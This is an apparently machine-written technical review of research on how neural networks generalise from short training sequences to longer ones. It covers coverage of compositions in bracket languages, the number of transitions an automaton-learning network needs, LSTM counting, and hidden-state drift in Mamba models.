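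For fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues prove that a threshold exponential in the size of the network is sufficient and, in general, necessary. A one-layer network with *p*-bit numbers can test whether a string contains at least 2^*p* copies of *a*. A network that always answers no agrees with it on every string shorter than 2^*p*.

| Result | Kind of model | Sufficient training length | What the proof assumes about the data |
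|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | automaton with *c* states | 2*c* − 2 | every string up to that length |
| Henry and colleagues | fixed-precision transformer | *C*, or about *sC* with far fewer strings | a random sample of strings |
| Yang and colleagues | fixed-precision transformer | exponential in network size | every string up to that length |
| Izzo and colleagues | limit transformer with one or two layers | grows with vocabulary, weights and 1/*ε* | agreement within *ε* on every short string |
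| Chen and colleagues | C-RASP with one layer | order of *T*² | every string up to that length |
| Yang and colleagues | C-RASP with two or more layers | no computable formula | every string up to the threshold |

### Diversity conditions

Building part of the solution into a learner's architecture can also reduce the number of cases it needs. Ahuja and Mansouri prove length and compositional generalisation for restricted versions of several architectures, including transformers and recurrent networks, provided that the training distribution is diverse enough. When they loosen the restrictions, their proofs require more diverse data.

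Their example of multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 shows how such a condition works. Suppose a model applies one learned function *φ* to each number, adds the results and takes the exponential of the sum. If *φ* is the logarithm, the model multiplies correctly. Let *d*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*) − log *x*. The training pairs fill a diamond that includes every pair (*x*, ½) with *x* above 0, so fitting them requires *d*(*x*) + *d*(½) = 0 for every *x*. Setting *x* = ½ gives *d*(½) = 0, so *d*(*x*) = 0 everywhere. The model has learned the logarithm exactly, so it will also be right in the corners of the square and for any number of factors.

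Diversity here means that each number takes all its possible values, which is a much weaker requirement than seeing every pair. If the training numbers ran only from 0.2 to 0.8, the data would not constrain *φ* outside that range and the argument would fail. The restriction on the architecture is just as important, because a model with a separate table entry for each pair would learn nothing about the corners. Ahuja and Mansouri therefore show that compositions missing from short training sequences need not cause errors if the model has the right rule for composing built in. Their proofs also assume zero training error.

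### The coverage principle

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, consider learners with no such built-in rule. They call two fragments of an input functionally equivalent if the fragments share at least *k* contexts in the training data and have the same correct output in each shared context. A learner may then replace one fragment with the other in a new input. They define coverage as the set of inputs that a chain of such replacements can reach from the training examples. This is wider than the usual sense, which includes only cases that occur in the data.

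Their principle is that coverage is necessary for a learner that can generalise only by replacing equivalent fragments. The training data doesn't constrain that learner's answers outside coverage. This claim is close to true by definition, so its interest depends on how well it describes real networks.

Chang and colleagues tested transformers on *two-hop* tasks, in which one random table combines the first two symbols into an intermediate result and a second combines that result with a third symbol. The transformers answered at chance level when a test required a table entry that never occurred in training. They learned to handle new combinations of familiar entries fastest when the data contained many shared contexts.

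The principle also leads to a prediction of how much data is needed, which a rough calculation can reproduce. With *m* symbols there are *m*² possible first pairs and *m* intermediate results, so about *m* pairs lead to each result. In *N* random training examples, a given pair occurs with about *N*/*m*² different third symbols, so two pairs with the same result share about *N*²/*m*⁵ third symbols. Linking every two pairs directly would take about *m*^2.5 examples, but a chain of replacements is enough. Ignoring logarithms, *m* pairs form one connected group once the chance of a link between any two is about 1/*m*. If one shared context makes a link, this happens when *N*²/*m*⁵ = 1/*m*, or *N* = *m*². If a link takes *k* shared contexts, the exponent becomes 2.5 − 0.5/*k*, the formula that Chang and colleagues derive.

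So the data needed should grow at least with the square of the number of symbols. Chang and colleagues measured an exponent of 2.26, which stayed about the same for networks of 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. This is close to the prediction for *k* = 2, but they didn't measure *k* independently, and any exponent between 2 and 2.5 would have matched some value of *k*. The measurement is therefore better evidence that the data requirement grows fast than that this particular mechanism causes the growth.

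In another task, the second symbol affects the answer twice, once through the intermediate result and once directly. Two pairs with the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if they also share their second symbol. As the principle predicts, this task was much harder to learn. Even with 50,000 of about 61,000 possible training combinations, a network had to train for a very long time to reach 96% accuracy on the rest.

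Two obstacles make it hard to apply the principle to longer sequences. First, the formal definition covers only inputs of a fixed length, so it doesn't allow replacing 01 with 0101 in a bracket string, although both belong to the same equivalence class in D_2. Second, Chang and colleagues list other ways a network can generalise, such as using algebraic properties like commutativity or reusing one operation at several positions, and they chose random tables to exclude these. Pert and colleagues' network reuses one merging operation throughout, so the principle doesn't imply that it must fail on unseen compositions. When a network succeeds outside coverage, Chang and colleagues attribute the success to one of these other mechanisms, which makes their principle hard to refute in the cases that matter most here.

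### From proofs to trained networks

The numerical thresholds are mostly useless as practical advice. For the proof of Henry and colleagues to apply to 32-bit numbers, the sum of *r* copies of any positive number must exceed the largest number. The smallest positive 32-bit number is about 1.4 × 10^−45 and the largest about 3.4 × 10^38, so *r* is more than 10^83, and *C* is larger still. Yet in their experiments, strings of tens or hundreds of symbols were often enough. They present the theorem as a guide to how the requirements grow and to the trade-off between length and sample size, for which the constants matter less.

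The gap exists partly because the bound covers every student that could fit the data, including those that training would never produce. In the alphabet task, the errors networks actually make may involve chains of only about 15 steps, one for each letter. The bound could then have the right shape with a far smaller *C*, as the experiments suggest, but the theorem does not prove this.

The learners in the proofs also differ from gradient descent. Henry and colleagues analyse one learner that accepts any network that fits the data, and another, called Guess & Check, that tries random parameter settings until one fits. Guess & Check is more likely to find functions that many settings produce, so the amount of data it needs grows more slowly with the student's width than it does for the first learner. Even the Guess & Check analysis overestimates how much more data a larger student needs. In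 the experiments, student size had no consistent effect, although extra layers made length generalisation substantially worse in the alphabet task.

A guarantee also depends on which long strings the experimenter tests. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, point out that if a learned function is wrong on even one long string, a test distribution could consist entirely of that string. Proofs must therefore either show that the learner finds the right function exactly or restrict the test strings. Golowich and colleagues restrict the test strings by assuming that each answer depends on a small, fixed number of earlier symbols. Henry and colleagues assume that long strings are random in the same way as short ones, so their guarantee does not cover a test set made up of the rarest cases, such as sums with the longest possible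 carry chain.

The bracket experiments on D_6 show most clearly that a network can make errors even when its training data are provably sufficient for another learner. Pert and colleagues' 256 million training strings included about 6.4 million of each length. If half of these were random invalid sequences, each of the 16,384 possible strings of 14 symbols would appear in that half about 195 times on average, except the valid ones, which the other half supplied. Shorter strings would be more frequent still. The training data therefore almost certainly included every string of up to 14 symbols, which is enough for Chen and colleagues' learner to identify D_6 exactly. The network still misclassified 1.5% of the long test strings. The data did not lack the necessary information, at least for a learner that prefers small automata, so if rare compositions contributed to the errors, it must be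 because of how the network learns from them.

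## Counting compositions in bracket languages

Pert and colleagues support their explanation of the errors on deep bracket languages by counting the merges that short and long strings require. How to interpret this count depends on exactly how their network merges.

### One merging rule in a balanced tree

Each symbol starts as a vector of 64 numbers. The model merges these vectors in pairs, in a balanced tree, using the same rule for every merge. A small three-layer network takes the two vectors side by side and produces a *gate* for each, which is a list of 64 weights. The rule transforms each vector, multiplies it by its gate, combines the results and passes them through another small network. The model computes its answer from the one vector left after the last merge. It has about 160,000 parameters.

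A string of 40 symbols takes six rounds of merging and a string of 500 takes nine, so no symbol goes through more than nine merges. In a plain recurrent network, the first symbol of a 500-symbol string goes through about 500 updates.

Pert and colleagues designed the merging rule to favour associativity. They also tried a training penalty for departures from associativity, but on nested lists and text classification, not on brackets. Exact associativity is not enough by itself, since the network scored 32.6% on arithmetic modulo 5 with plain addition as the merging rule, compared with 100% with the learned rule.

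Pert and colleagues tested their network on 21 tasks that a finite automaton can solve. These included the bracket languages D_2, D_3, D_4, D_6, D_8 and D_12, as well as parity, cycle navigation and prefix languages. They compared the network with ten other architectures and trained each model three times from different random seeds. On the long test strings, their network averaged 100% on every task except D_6, D_8 and D_12, but it scored 100% on those three at the training lengths.

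### Accuracy on the bracket languages

The table gives average accuracy on strings of 41 to 500 symbols for five of the networks, all trained on strings of up to 40.

| Network | D_4 | D_6 | D_8 | D_12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pert and colleagues' tree network | 100.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 96.0% |
| Plain recurrent network | 95.0% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Transformer with randomised positions | 97.6% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
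| Transformer without position labels | 99.5% | 96.5% | 89.0% | 81.3% |
| Balanced tree with a different merging rule | 84.6% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 90.5% |

These percentages make the networks look better at recognising balanced strings than they are. Balanced strings have even length, so every test string of odd length should be rejected. If half of the even-length test strings are balanced, then a quarter of all test strings are, and a model that rejects everything scores 75%. Several weak networks in the comparison scored between 73% and 76% on D_6, D_8 and D_12. If the tree network's errors were all rejections of balanced strings, it got 6% of the balanced strings wrong on D_6 and 16% on D_12.

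The averages also hide large differences between seeds. On D_6, the tree network's three runs scored 99.9%, 95.7% and 99.9%. Each run drew 256 million strings from the same generator, so the three training sets must have contained nearly the same compositions at nearly the same rates. Coverage can therefore explain at most why errors were possible, not why one run made dozens of times as many as either of the others.

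The plain recurrent network is a useful comparison because it needs only the automaton's transitions, and short strings contain all of them even for D_12. Its three runs on D_12 scored 96.9%, 81.8% and 99.3%. Pert and colleagues suggest that the network is sensitive to its initial weights. The training data for the 81.8% run included every transition, so unseen transitions do not explain its low score.

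The transformer with randomised positions did better than the tree network on D_12, the only statistically significant win for a rival in the comparison. In training, each short string is given increasing but irregularly spaced position numbers from a much longer range, so the model has already been trained on high position numbers when it is tested on long strings. Its accuracy hardly changed between D_6 and D_12, whereas one would expect a drop if rare deep compositions caused most of its errors. It also made errors on D_2 (98.2% accuracy) and D_3 (92.5%), where the compositions are easy.

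The transformer without position labels trained on the same kind of data and scored 17 points lower on D_12. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, also found that position encodings strongly affect whether a small transformer generalises to longer sequences, and that different tasks need different encodings. One theory they examined predicts that bounded bracket languages are easy for transformers. They found, however, that theories are wrong more often when they predict a task is easy than when they predict it is hard, because training may not find a solution even when one exists.

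The network in the last row of the table is the study's closest thing to a control. It also merges neighbours in a balanced tree and trained on the same distribution of strings, so it needs much the same compositions and had the same opportunity to learn them. Its merging rule lacks the bias toward associativity, and it scored 14 points lower on D_6. It also scored lower on D_4 than on D_12, although deep compositions are much rarer in D_12.

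### Longer training strings

Pert and colleagues then raised the maximum training length to 60, 100 and 150 symbols for the tree network and the plain recurrent network. They tested each model on strings longer than its training maximum, up to 500 symbols.

| Longest training string | D_6, tree | D_6, recurrent | D_8, tree | D_8, recurrent | D_12, tree | D_12, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
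| 40 | 98.5% | 97.1% | 98.1% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| 60 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 96.9% | 87.3% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 87.2% |
| 150 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The tree network reaches 100% on D_6 once the length limit is 60, and at least 99.9% on D_8 and D_12 once it is 100. But its average on D_8 fell when the limit rose from 40 to 60, because one run dropped to 91.5%. With three runs per setting, a difference of two or three points could easily be luck, and so could the smaller improvement on D_6 from 98.5% to 100%.

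On D_12, the recurrent network's performance fell before it improved. Pert and colleagues take this instability as a sign that, for complex languages, the structure of the monoid may be easier to learn than that of the automaton. On D_8, however, the recurrent network did better at both shorter training lengths.

### How Pert and colleagues counted

To find which compositions the strings contain, Pert and colleagues simulated the tree without the neural network. A program cut each sampled string where the network would cut it, worked out the equivalence class of every piece, and recorded which pairs of classes met in a merge. It sampled about a million merges for each of five ranges of string length: 10–40, 42–60, 62–100, 102–150 and 480–500. Within a range, each sampled length contributed equally. The researchers left out the first round because there are only four ways to join two single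 symbols, and these would have dominated the counts.

As further simplifications, they sampled only accepted strings and counted only classes that contain strings of even length. Accepted strings always have even length, and after the first round the tree cuts them into pieces of even length, so 73 of D_6's 141 classes remain. They chose D_6 because it was among the languages that were difficult for the network but was still small enough to draw.

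The results are heatmaps in which each cell's colour shows the logarithm of the frequency of one pair of classes. In the heatmap for lengths 10 to 40, most pairs are rare or absent, and the frequent ones cluster among the first 16 classes or so. The program numbered classes in the order it found them, so these are mostly classes of short, simple pieces. More cells fill in from length 62 onwards, and the heatmap for lengths 480 to 500 is much denser. Pert and colleagues link this contrast to the accuracy figures and conclude that training on short strings failed because it did not cover the rare compositions.

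The 73 classes give 5,329 pairs, but only 2,048 of them (38%) can occur in an accepted string, so even the fullest possible heatmap would be mostly empty. Joining some of the other pairs would exceed six levels of depth. Others include a piece that spans all six levels and so must start at one particular depth. If that depth is odd, the pair is impossible, because the tree always begins its pieces after an even number of symbols, where the depth is even.

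A pair whose cell is blank in the first heatmap may also have appeared in training. A million merges from lengths 10 to 40 correspond to about 107,000 strings. If half the strings of each even length were accepted, the training run for D_6 contained about 590 million merges from accepted strings in that range. A pair that occurs once in a million merges would have about a 37% chance of leaving its cell blank, yet it would have occurred around 590 times in training. Separating pairs that never occur from pairs that occur hundreds of times requires working out which pairs the tree allows.

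### Merges that short strings cannot contain

The two pieces of any pair in D_6 fit into 24 symbols, but the network cuts strings at fixed positions, so the requirement is much stricter.

In a merge, the left-hand piece has 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 symbols, and the number of symbols before it is a multiple of twice its length. A 40-symbol string therefore has only one merge of two 16-symbol pieces, which joins the first 16 symbols to the next 16. The last eight are merged in a later round. In such a string, a left-hand piece of 16 or 32 symbols always begins at the start, where no bracket is open, so any left-hand piece that begins inside an open bracket has at most eight symbols.

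A piece that starts six levels deep, closes all six brackets and opens six more has at least 12 symbols. As the left half of a merge, it must therefore be 16 symbols long and cannot start before symbol 33. If the right half does the same, it occupies symbols 49 to 64 and six closing brackets must follow, so this merge first appears in accepted strings of 70 symbols. Merging two balanced halves that are each six deep takes only 32 symbols, because the first half can start the string.

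Rejected strings do not fill the gap. A random string might begin with a piece of this class, but its first symbol would close a bracket that was never opened. The network would learn only that the string is invalid, not what the merge should preserve when the piece begins six levels deep.

For an even depth limit *n*, let *P* be the smallest power of two that is at least 2*n*. Strings of up to 4*P* + *n* symbols then contain every merge that accepted strings of D_*n* can require, and one of these merges appears in no shorter string. This length is 18 symbols for D_2, 36 for D_4, 70 for D_6, 72 for D_8 and 140 for D_12. The same reasoning gives 34 for D_3.

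At a training length of 40, the tree network scored 100% on the three languages whose requirement is below 40 and less than 100% on the three whose requirement is above it. This is better evidence for the coverage explanation than the heatmaps, and it makes the strong version of the claim plausible again for this network on D_6. But it compares only six languages, and deeper languages are harder in other ways. D_4 has 56 classes and D_6 has 141, which the network has to distinguish using 64 numbers. Even if every pair had been available, it would not be surprising for the network to start failing somewhere between D_4 and D_6.

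The results with longer training strings fit this explanation less well. When trained on strings of up to 60 symbols, the tree network scored 100.0% on D_6 in all three runs, although complete coverage of D_6 requires strings of up to 70. There are 64 merges in which both pieces touch depth zero and depth six, one for each combination of starting, middle and final depth, each of which can be 0, 2, 4 or 6. Accepted strings of up to 40 symbols contain 23 of these merges, strings of up to 60 contain 34, and strings of up to 70 contain all 64.

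The other 30 are not rare in long strings. In a long string drawn uniformly from D_6, about 65% of the 64-symbol pieces from the middle touch both limits. The tests on strings of up to 500 symbols must have required unseen merges many times, and the network got them right. On D_12 it reached 99.9% after training on strings of up to 100 symbols, well short of 140. With training strings of up to 150 symbols, long enough for every merge to occur, it stayed at 99.9%.

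Pert and colleagues write that complete generalisation requires some exposure to every composition that can occur in testing. The 98.5% on D_6 is not complete generalisation, so it does not strictly contradict this claim, but it is hard to reconcile with it. Two of the three runs misclassified only about one string in a thousand, although their training data could not contain most of the 64 merges above. The result at length 60 is even harder to reconcile with the claim, because generalisation there was complete as far as the test could measure.

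### Working out products that were never shown

Outside bracket languages, there is clearer evidence that a network can fill in a composition table from part of it. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained small networks on the ways of rearranging five objects. The table gives the result of doing one rearrangement after another. The networks saw a random 40% of its entries and had to predict the other 8,640.

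All 20 runs memorised the training entries within 400 steps but stayed at chance on the unseen entries for tens of thousands of steps before getting them right. The median run passed 95% accuracy on the unseen entries at step 64,050.

Jeong and colleagues explain the delay as a search for a particular representation of the 120 rearrangements. They calculated this representation from the task's symmetry before training, and when they restricted the network to it from the start, the network generalised after 150 steps from the same 40% of the table. So even with the same data, the way a network represents the pieces can affect how long it takes to fill in the missing entries, and whether it does so within a given training run.

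This carries over to brackets only in part. Jeong and colleagues' calculation relies on the fact that every rearrangement can be undone, but pieces of bracket string usually cannot be, since a piece that goes too deep makes the string invalid whatever follows. A random 40% of a table also shows each element in many combinations, on both sides, whereas short strings systematically omit the entries that involve the deepest pieces. The experiment does refute the general idea that a network must see every composition.

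### Clusters in the network's vectors

Pert and colleagues also looked for signs of the monoid in the vectors that the trained tree network produced. They took the vectors for all strings of up to 12 symbols, which is long enough to reach every class of D_6, and compared a model trained on strings of up to 40 symbols with one trained on strings of up to 150. Plotted in two dimensions, the vectors formed clusters that matched the equivalence classes. If the network had been imitating the automaton, the vectors would probably have formed about eight clusters, one for each state.

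They then clustered the vectors into *k* groups, for values of *k* around 141, and measured how well the groups matched the true classes. The match was closer for the model trained up to 150. A second measure, of how cleanly the groups separate, peaked at exactly 141 for that model and had no clear peak for the other.

All these short strings occurred many times in both models' training data, but less often in the better model's. With lengths drawn uniformly, and counting only the random half of the data, each string of 12 symbols occurred about 780 times in training up to 40 and about 210 times in training up to 150. So the longer training strings must have improved the vectors for short pieces by some means other than more exposure to short strings. One explanation, which fits the coverage account, is that training does not push a network to separate two classes until it includes a merge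 where the difference matters, and for some classes those merges occur only in longer strings. Alternatively, the longer strings may have made the task harder, so that it required tidier vectors. This comparison cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Clusters show that information about the class is present, but not that the network uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested for both in small transformers that predict which of 20 or more kinds of bracket should close next. They could read the nesting depth from the internal vectors, but removing the directions that encoded it had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking each closing bracket's attention to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points.

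The caution applies less strongly to the tree network. A transformer can fetch the matching bracket directly from an earlier position, whereas in the tree a piece passes on only its merged vector. If the network answers correctly whatever surrounds a piece, the vector must hold everything about the piece that matters. But the clusters don't show whether the merging rule treats all members of a class alike when it meets an unfamiliar partner, and that is where errors from missing compositions would arise. As future work, Pert and colleagues propose a more direct test, which would identify the classes from the vectors, estimate the network's own composition table and compare it with the true one. If the wrong entries were mainly those absent from training, the coverage explanation would have much stronger support.

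### From the counts to a cause

Pert and colleagues counted compositions and measured accuracy, but they did not vary how often a composition occurred while keeping everything else fixed. They nevertheless state in their appendix that the difference between the heatmaps "directly explains" the results. In the main text, they more cautiously call the sparsity consistent with the results.

Raising the maximum training length changes several things besides coverage, including the number of merging rounds. Training strings of up to 100 symbols take up to seven rounds and strings of up to 150 take up to eight, closer to the nine rounds of the longest tests. The number of rounds cannot fully explain the gain on D_6, because strings of 40 and 60 symbols both take six. But raising the maximum from 40 to 60 increases the share of training strings that need the sixth round from 20% to 47%, which gives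 the network more practice with its own merged vectors. Extra rounds alone did no visible damage on D_4, where the network handled nine rounds perfectly after training on at most six.

The generator also differed, with noise and a bias towards depth only at the training lengths. When Pert and colleagues raised the training limit to 60, they extended the noisy, biased generator to 60 and removed strings of 41 to 60 symbols from the test. If the counting program followed the same procedure, as they describe, the heatmaps for short and long strings also come from different generators. The bias probably works against their conclusion, since it makes deep pieces more common in training, but the heatmaps are not enough to tell how much of the contrast comes from length.

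*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) uses a cleaner design. It trains a model on 10,000 bracket strings of at most 40 symbols, then runs two tests. The first uses strings of up to 2,560 symbols generated by the same random procedure, so errors are due to length and whatever comes with it, such as new compositions. The second also changes the style of the strings, which begin with a run of opening brackets and then open and close one bracket over and over.

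Counting only accepted strings also leaves out the rejected ones, whose pieces the network has to merge too. These make up about half of the training data, or three quarters if all odd-length strings are rejected. The published accuracies do not separate balanced strings that the network rejected from unbalanced ones that it accepted. If many of the errors were of the second kind, the missing entries would have to be among pairs that the heatmaps exclude. Many such errors seem unlikely, because nearly all the unbalanced test strings are random and so break the rules early and often. This also makes them easy to reject, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the network would detect a single misplaced bracket.

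Pert and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on the training length or number of strings needed for sufficient coverage, and no account of which compositions matter for a given task. For D_*n* and their particular tree, every merge becomes possible at length 4*P* + *n*. The network needed a shorter length on D_6, so the formula does not identify which merges the network could do without, or how often it must see the others. Henry and colleagues proved a bound, but it does not cover bracket languages.

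## Coverage of transitions and hidden states

Pert and colleagues counted pairs of classes, but a network that reads one symbol at a time needs to learn an automaton's transitions. It stores its place in the string as a list of numbers, called its hidden state. Researchers have studied which transitions and hidden states occur in training.

### Four hundred examples per transition

Valvoda and colleagues measured how many examples of each transition a network needs. They randomly generated 2,800 *finite-state transducers*, automata that write output as they change state. Each had 10 to 100 states, ten input symbols and 30 output symbols. For each transducer, they produced 20,000 distinct input-output pairs by taking random walks of at most 50 steps through it. They also tried 40,000 pairs for transducers with 29 to 39 states, because accuracy dropped in that range. They trained on four fifths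 of the pairs and tested on the rest.

Their model had two LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they store and forget. One read the input, and the other wrote the output using attention over every input position. Each had two layers of 200 units. The model either learned a transducer almost perfectly or failed almost completely, and the threshold was about 400 training examples per transition. In the few intermediate cases, the early transitions had enough examples and accounted for the correct answers.

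A rough calculation shows why the trouble began at around 30 states. A transducer with 30 states and ten input symbols has up to 300 transitions, so crossing each one 400 times takes 120,000 crossings. With 16,000 training strings, that requires an average of 7.5 crossings per string if the walks cover the transitions evenly, and more in practice because every walk begins at the same state.

The figure of 400 examples per transition is specific to this network and this kind of data. With 300 units per layer instead of 200, the model succeeded with fewer examples per transition. The effect of the number of examples is also hard to separate from that of task size, because with a fixed number of strings, a larger transducer has more transitions to learn and fewer examples of each.

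The test pairs came from the same random walks as the training pairs, so the experiment did not test length generalisation. The limit explains little for bracket strings. If half of Pert and colleagues' training strings for D_6 were random sequences, at least 850,000 of them opened seven brackets in a row, which is enough to trigger the transition from six open brackets to rejection. That would be about 2,000 times the limit, yet their networks still made errors on long strings.

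Valvoda and colleagues also found a counterexample to their own rule. SCAN is a benchmark in which a model translates simple commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. The smallest transducer for SCAN has 7,728 states and therefore at least 7,727 transitions. To provide 400 examples of each transition, 20,000 commands would have to cross more than 150 transitions each on average, but SCAN commands are short phrases. The model still learned SCAN almost perfectly from a random split.

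Their explanation is that a small grammar generated SCAN, and a transducer is a clumsy way to describe it. A grammar needs one rule for "twice", whereas a transducer needs separate states for each phrase it may have to repeat. They suggest that coverage of grammar rules might better predict success on SCAN. As with brackets, the right unit to count depends on how the network computes.

### Training windows for networks that count

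Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, varied the training lengths. They used the language *a*^*n* *b*^*n*, whose strings have *n* copies of *a* and then *n* copies of *b*, and the corresponding languages with three and four letters. Each language has exactly one string for each *n*, so coverage means which values of *n* appear in training and how often.

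The LSTM read one letter at a time and predicted which letters could come next. Once the first *b* appears, the rest of the string is determined, and the network has to predict exactly when it ends. After every 1,000 training strings, Suzgun and colleagues froze the weights and tested *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the network had failed five times. They ran each setting with ten sets of initial weights.

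They compared training windows of *n* from 1 to 30, 1 to 50, and 50 to 100. Networks trained on wider windows counted correctly further beyond the training range, even though a wider window gives each value of *n* fewer examples (about 20 per 1,000 strings for 1 to 50, against 33 for 1 to 30). Networks trained on 50 to 100 also learned most shorter strings in the two- and three-letter languages.

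Suzgun and colleagues tried four distributions of *n* within the window from 1 to 50: uniform, mostly short, mostly long, and a U shape with many short and many long strings. The uniform distribution worked best for all three languages. Networks trained on mostly long strings made errors on short strings in the three- and four-letter languages. By the paper's formula for that distribution, the shortest string comes up about three times in ten million draws, so the networks had almost certainly never seen it. This is the weak claim about rare cases, except that here the short strings are the rare ones.

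Coverage doesn't explain all of their results. Ten runs on the three-letter language with the same window and distribution reached a similar training loss, yet each first failed at a different length. The successes are also hard to explain by which transitions appeared in training alone. An automaton that recognises *a*^*n* *b*^*n* needs a new state for every additional *a*, so every *n* above 50 requires transitions that training never contained. The networks still handled many of these values of *n* by counting, with the activations of some units rising steadily with each *a* and falling with each *b*.

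Given 1,000 copies of *a* followed by 1,000 of *b*, a 36-unit network that counted in this way predicted the end three letters too early. It had evidently learned what to do with each letter, but its stored count was slightly off.

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) later set a stricter test in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to accept or reject strings in 18 languages. They made many of the invalid strings by changing a few symbols in valid ones, so that a network could not succeed by spotting obvious differences. Majority was the only language outside the regular languages (those a finite automaton can recognise) on which any of the three kinds of network generalised perfectly to longer strings. It asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s, so it can be solved by counting. The recurrent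 networks generalised perfectly on more of the languages than the transformer.

### Why hidden states drift past the training length

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, examined a similar problem in language models. The models they studied, which include Mamba and Mamba-2, compress all the text so far into a state of fixed size. At each token (a word or part of a word), the model multiplies the old state by a set of numbers and adds a contribution from the new token. Its next prediction depends on earlier text only through this state, which starts at zero.

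Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, at each position in a text. Lower is better, and perplexity should fall or stay level as a model reads more context. But in released Mamba models trained on pieces of 2,048 tokens, perplexity rose after about that position. Models they trained from scratch did better with longer pieces, and larger models needed longer pieces than smaller ones.

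The state of a released Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters also changed with position, and its standard deviation was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. To see how this can happen, suppose one number in the state is multiplied by *a* at every step and then receives a random contribution of constant size. If *a* is 0.999, old contributions fade, and the variance reaches 98% of its final value by position 2,048. If *a* is 1, old contributions never fade, and the standard deviation grows with the square root of the position, so it doubles between 2,048 and 8,192. Training on 2,048 tokens doesn't directly penalise what happens at later positions. In the real model, only some parts of the state drifted, and most stayed stable.

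The *unexplored states hypothesis* is that recurrent models fail on long sequences because training exposes them to only some of the states that long sequences produce. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute the failure to a distribution of states that keeps changing beyond the training length. Large states are not themselves the cause, since one of the repaired models described below had larger states than the original at almost every position.

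They also found that training on more text, in pieces of the same length, made the failure worse. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters, trained on pieces of 1,024 tokens, still worked on longer texts early in training. It began to fail after about 13 billion tokens, more than 7.5 times the amount that a standard rule recommends for a model of its size. Their explanation is that the model first learns to predict text reasonably well from any state, and then overfits to the states that arise soon after starting from a zero state.

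A second measurement supports this account. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared a model's prediction from a whole text with its prediction after removing the beginning. In a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, removing tokens thousands of positions back changed the prediction substantially, although such distant tokens should usually matter little.

The effect of extra training is the most informative result for the claim about short training sequences. Training on more text hurt performance on long texts, as one would expect if short pieces cannot produce the necessary states. If those states were merely rare in training, more text should have helped. But the training recipe matters too, since in another experiment, lengthening the learning-rate warmup from 10% to 25% of training also hurt performance on long texts.

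### Starting training from other states

To test the hypothesis, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training released Mamba-2 models with nonzero starting states. They set these states in four ways, each bringing them closer to the states that long texts produce.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise with one fixed variance | slight gain | no gain | no gain |
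| Fitted noise, with the mean and variance of real final states | large gain | large gain | still failed |
| State passing: the final state of an unrelated sequence | worked to 32,000 tokens | worked to 32,000 | worked to 32,000 |
| Truncated backpropagation: the final state of the preceding chunk of the same text | worked to 32,000 tokens | worked to 32,000 | worked to 32,000 |

These results took 100 further training steps, about 0.02% of the original training budget. With 500 steps of state passing, Mamba-2 models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens kept their perplexity low on sequences of up to 128,000.

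In truncated backpropagation, the model processes a long text in chunks and carries the state forward, but training adjusts the weights using one chunk at a time. In state passing, the starting state comes from a different text, so the chunks are not linked. The two methods worked about equally well, so the models did not need long continuous texts to learn to handle long sequences. Unlike experiments that lengthen the training strings, as Pert and colleagues did, state passing changes which states the model sees without changing the length of each training sequence.

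That separation is less clean for state passing than it looks. The final state of one sequence becomes the starting state of another, and the state resets to zero only 10% of the time, so it carries through ten sequences, or about 20,000 tokens, on average. Fitted noise is a stricter test because none of its starting states come from a long run. It fixed the two smaller models but not the largest, which may be because independent noise misses the dependencies between parts of a large model's state.

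Perplexity could stay low even if a model ignored distant text, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tested tasks that require remembering it. After fine-tuning with fitted noise on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the 780-million-parameter model found a five-digit key with perfect accuracy in texts of 256,000 tokens. Exact copying improved less. A small Mamba-2 model trained to copy sequences of 50 to 100 symbols got 27% of the symbols right at length 300 without state passing and 47% with it. More varied states helped, but the model still didn't learn to copy reliably.

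### Different outcomes from the same short sequences

Several groups returned to the hypothesis in 2026. Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, found much the same failure in images. They trained Mamba to redraw handwritten characters from small patches taken at random positions. Models trained on up to 1,024 patches improved until they were given about twice that number, then collapsed at about four times. The collapse came at about the same multiple regardless of the model's depth or state size.

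Longer sequences in this task contain more patches of the same image, so they seem unlikely to require rare compositions. Rathjens and colleagues instead found that training length affected how fast the model updated its state. When they switched to a second image partway through, a model trained on up to 1,024 patches had replaced the first image after 8,192 patches of the second, while a model trained on up to 4,096 still showed traces of the first. They replicated the failure but did not test whether the four starting states fix it.

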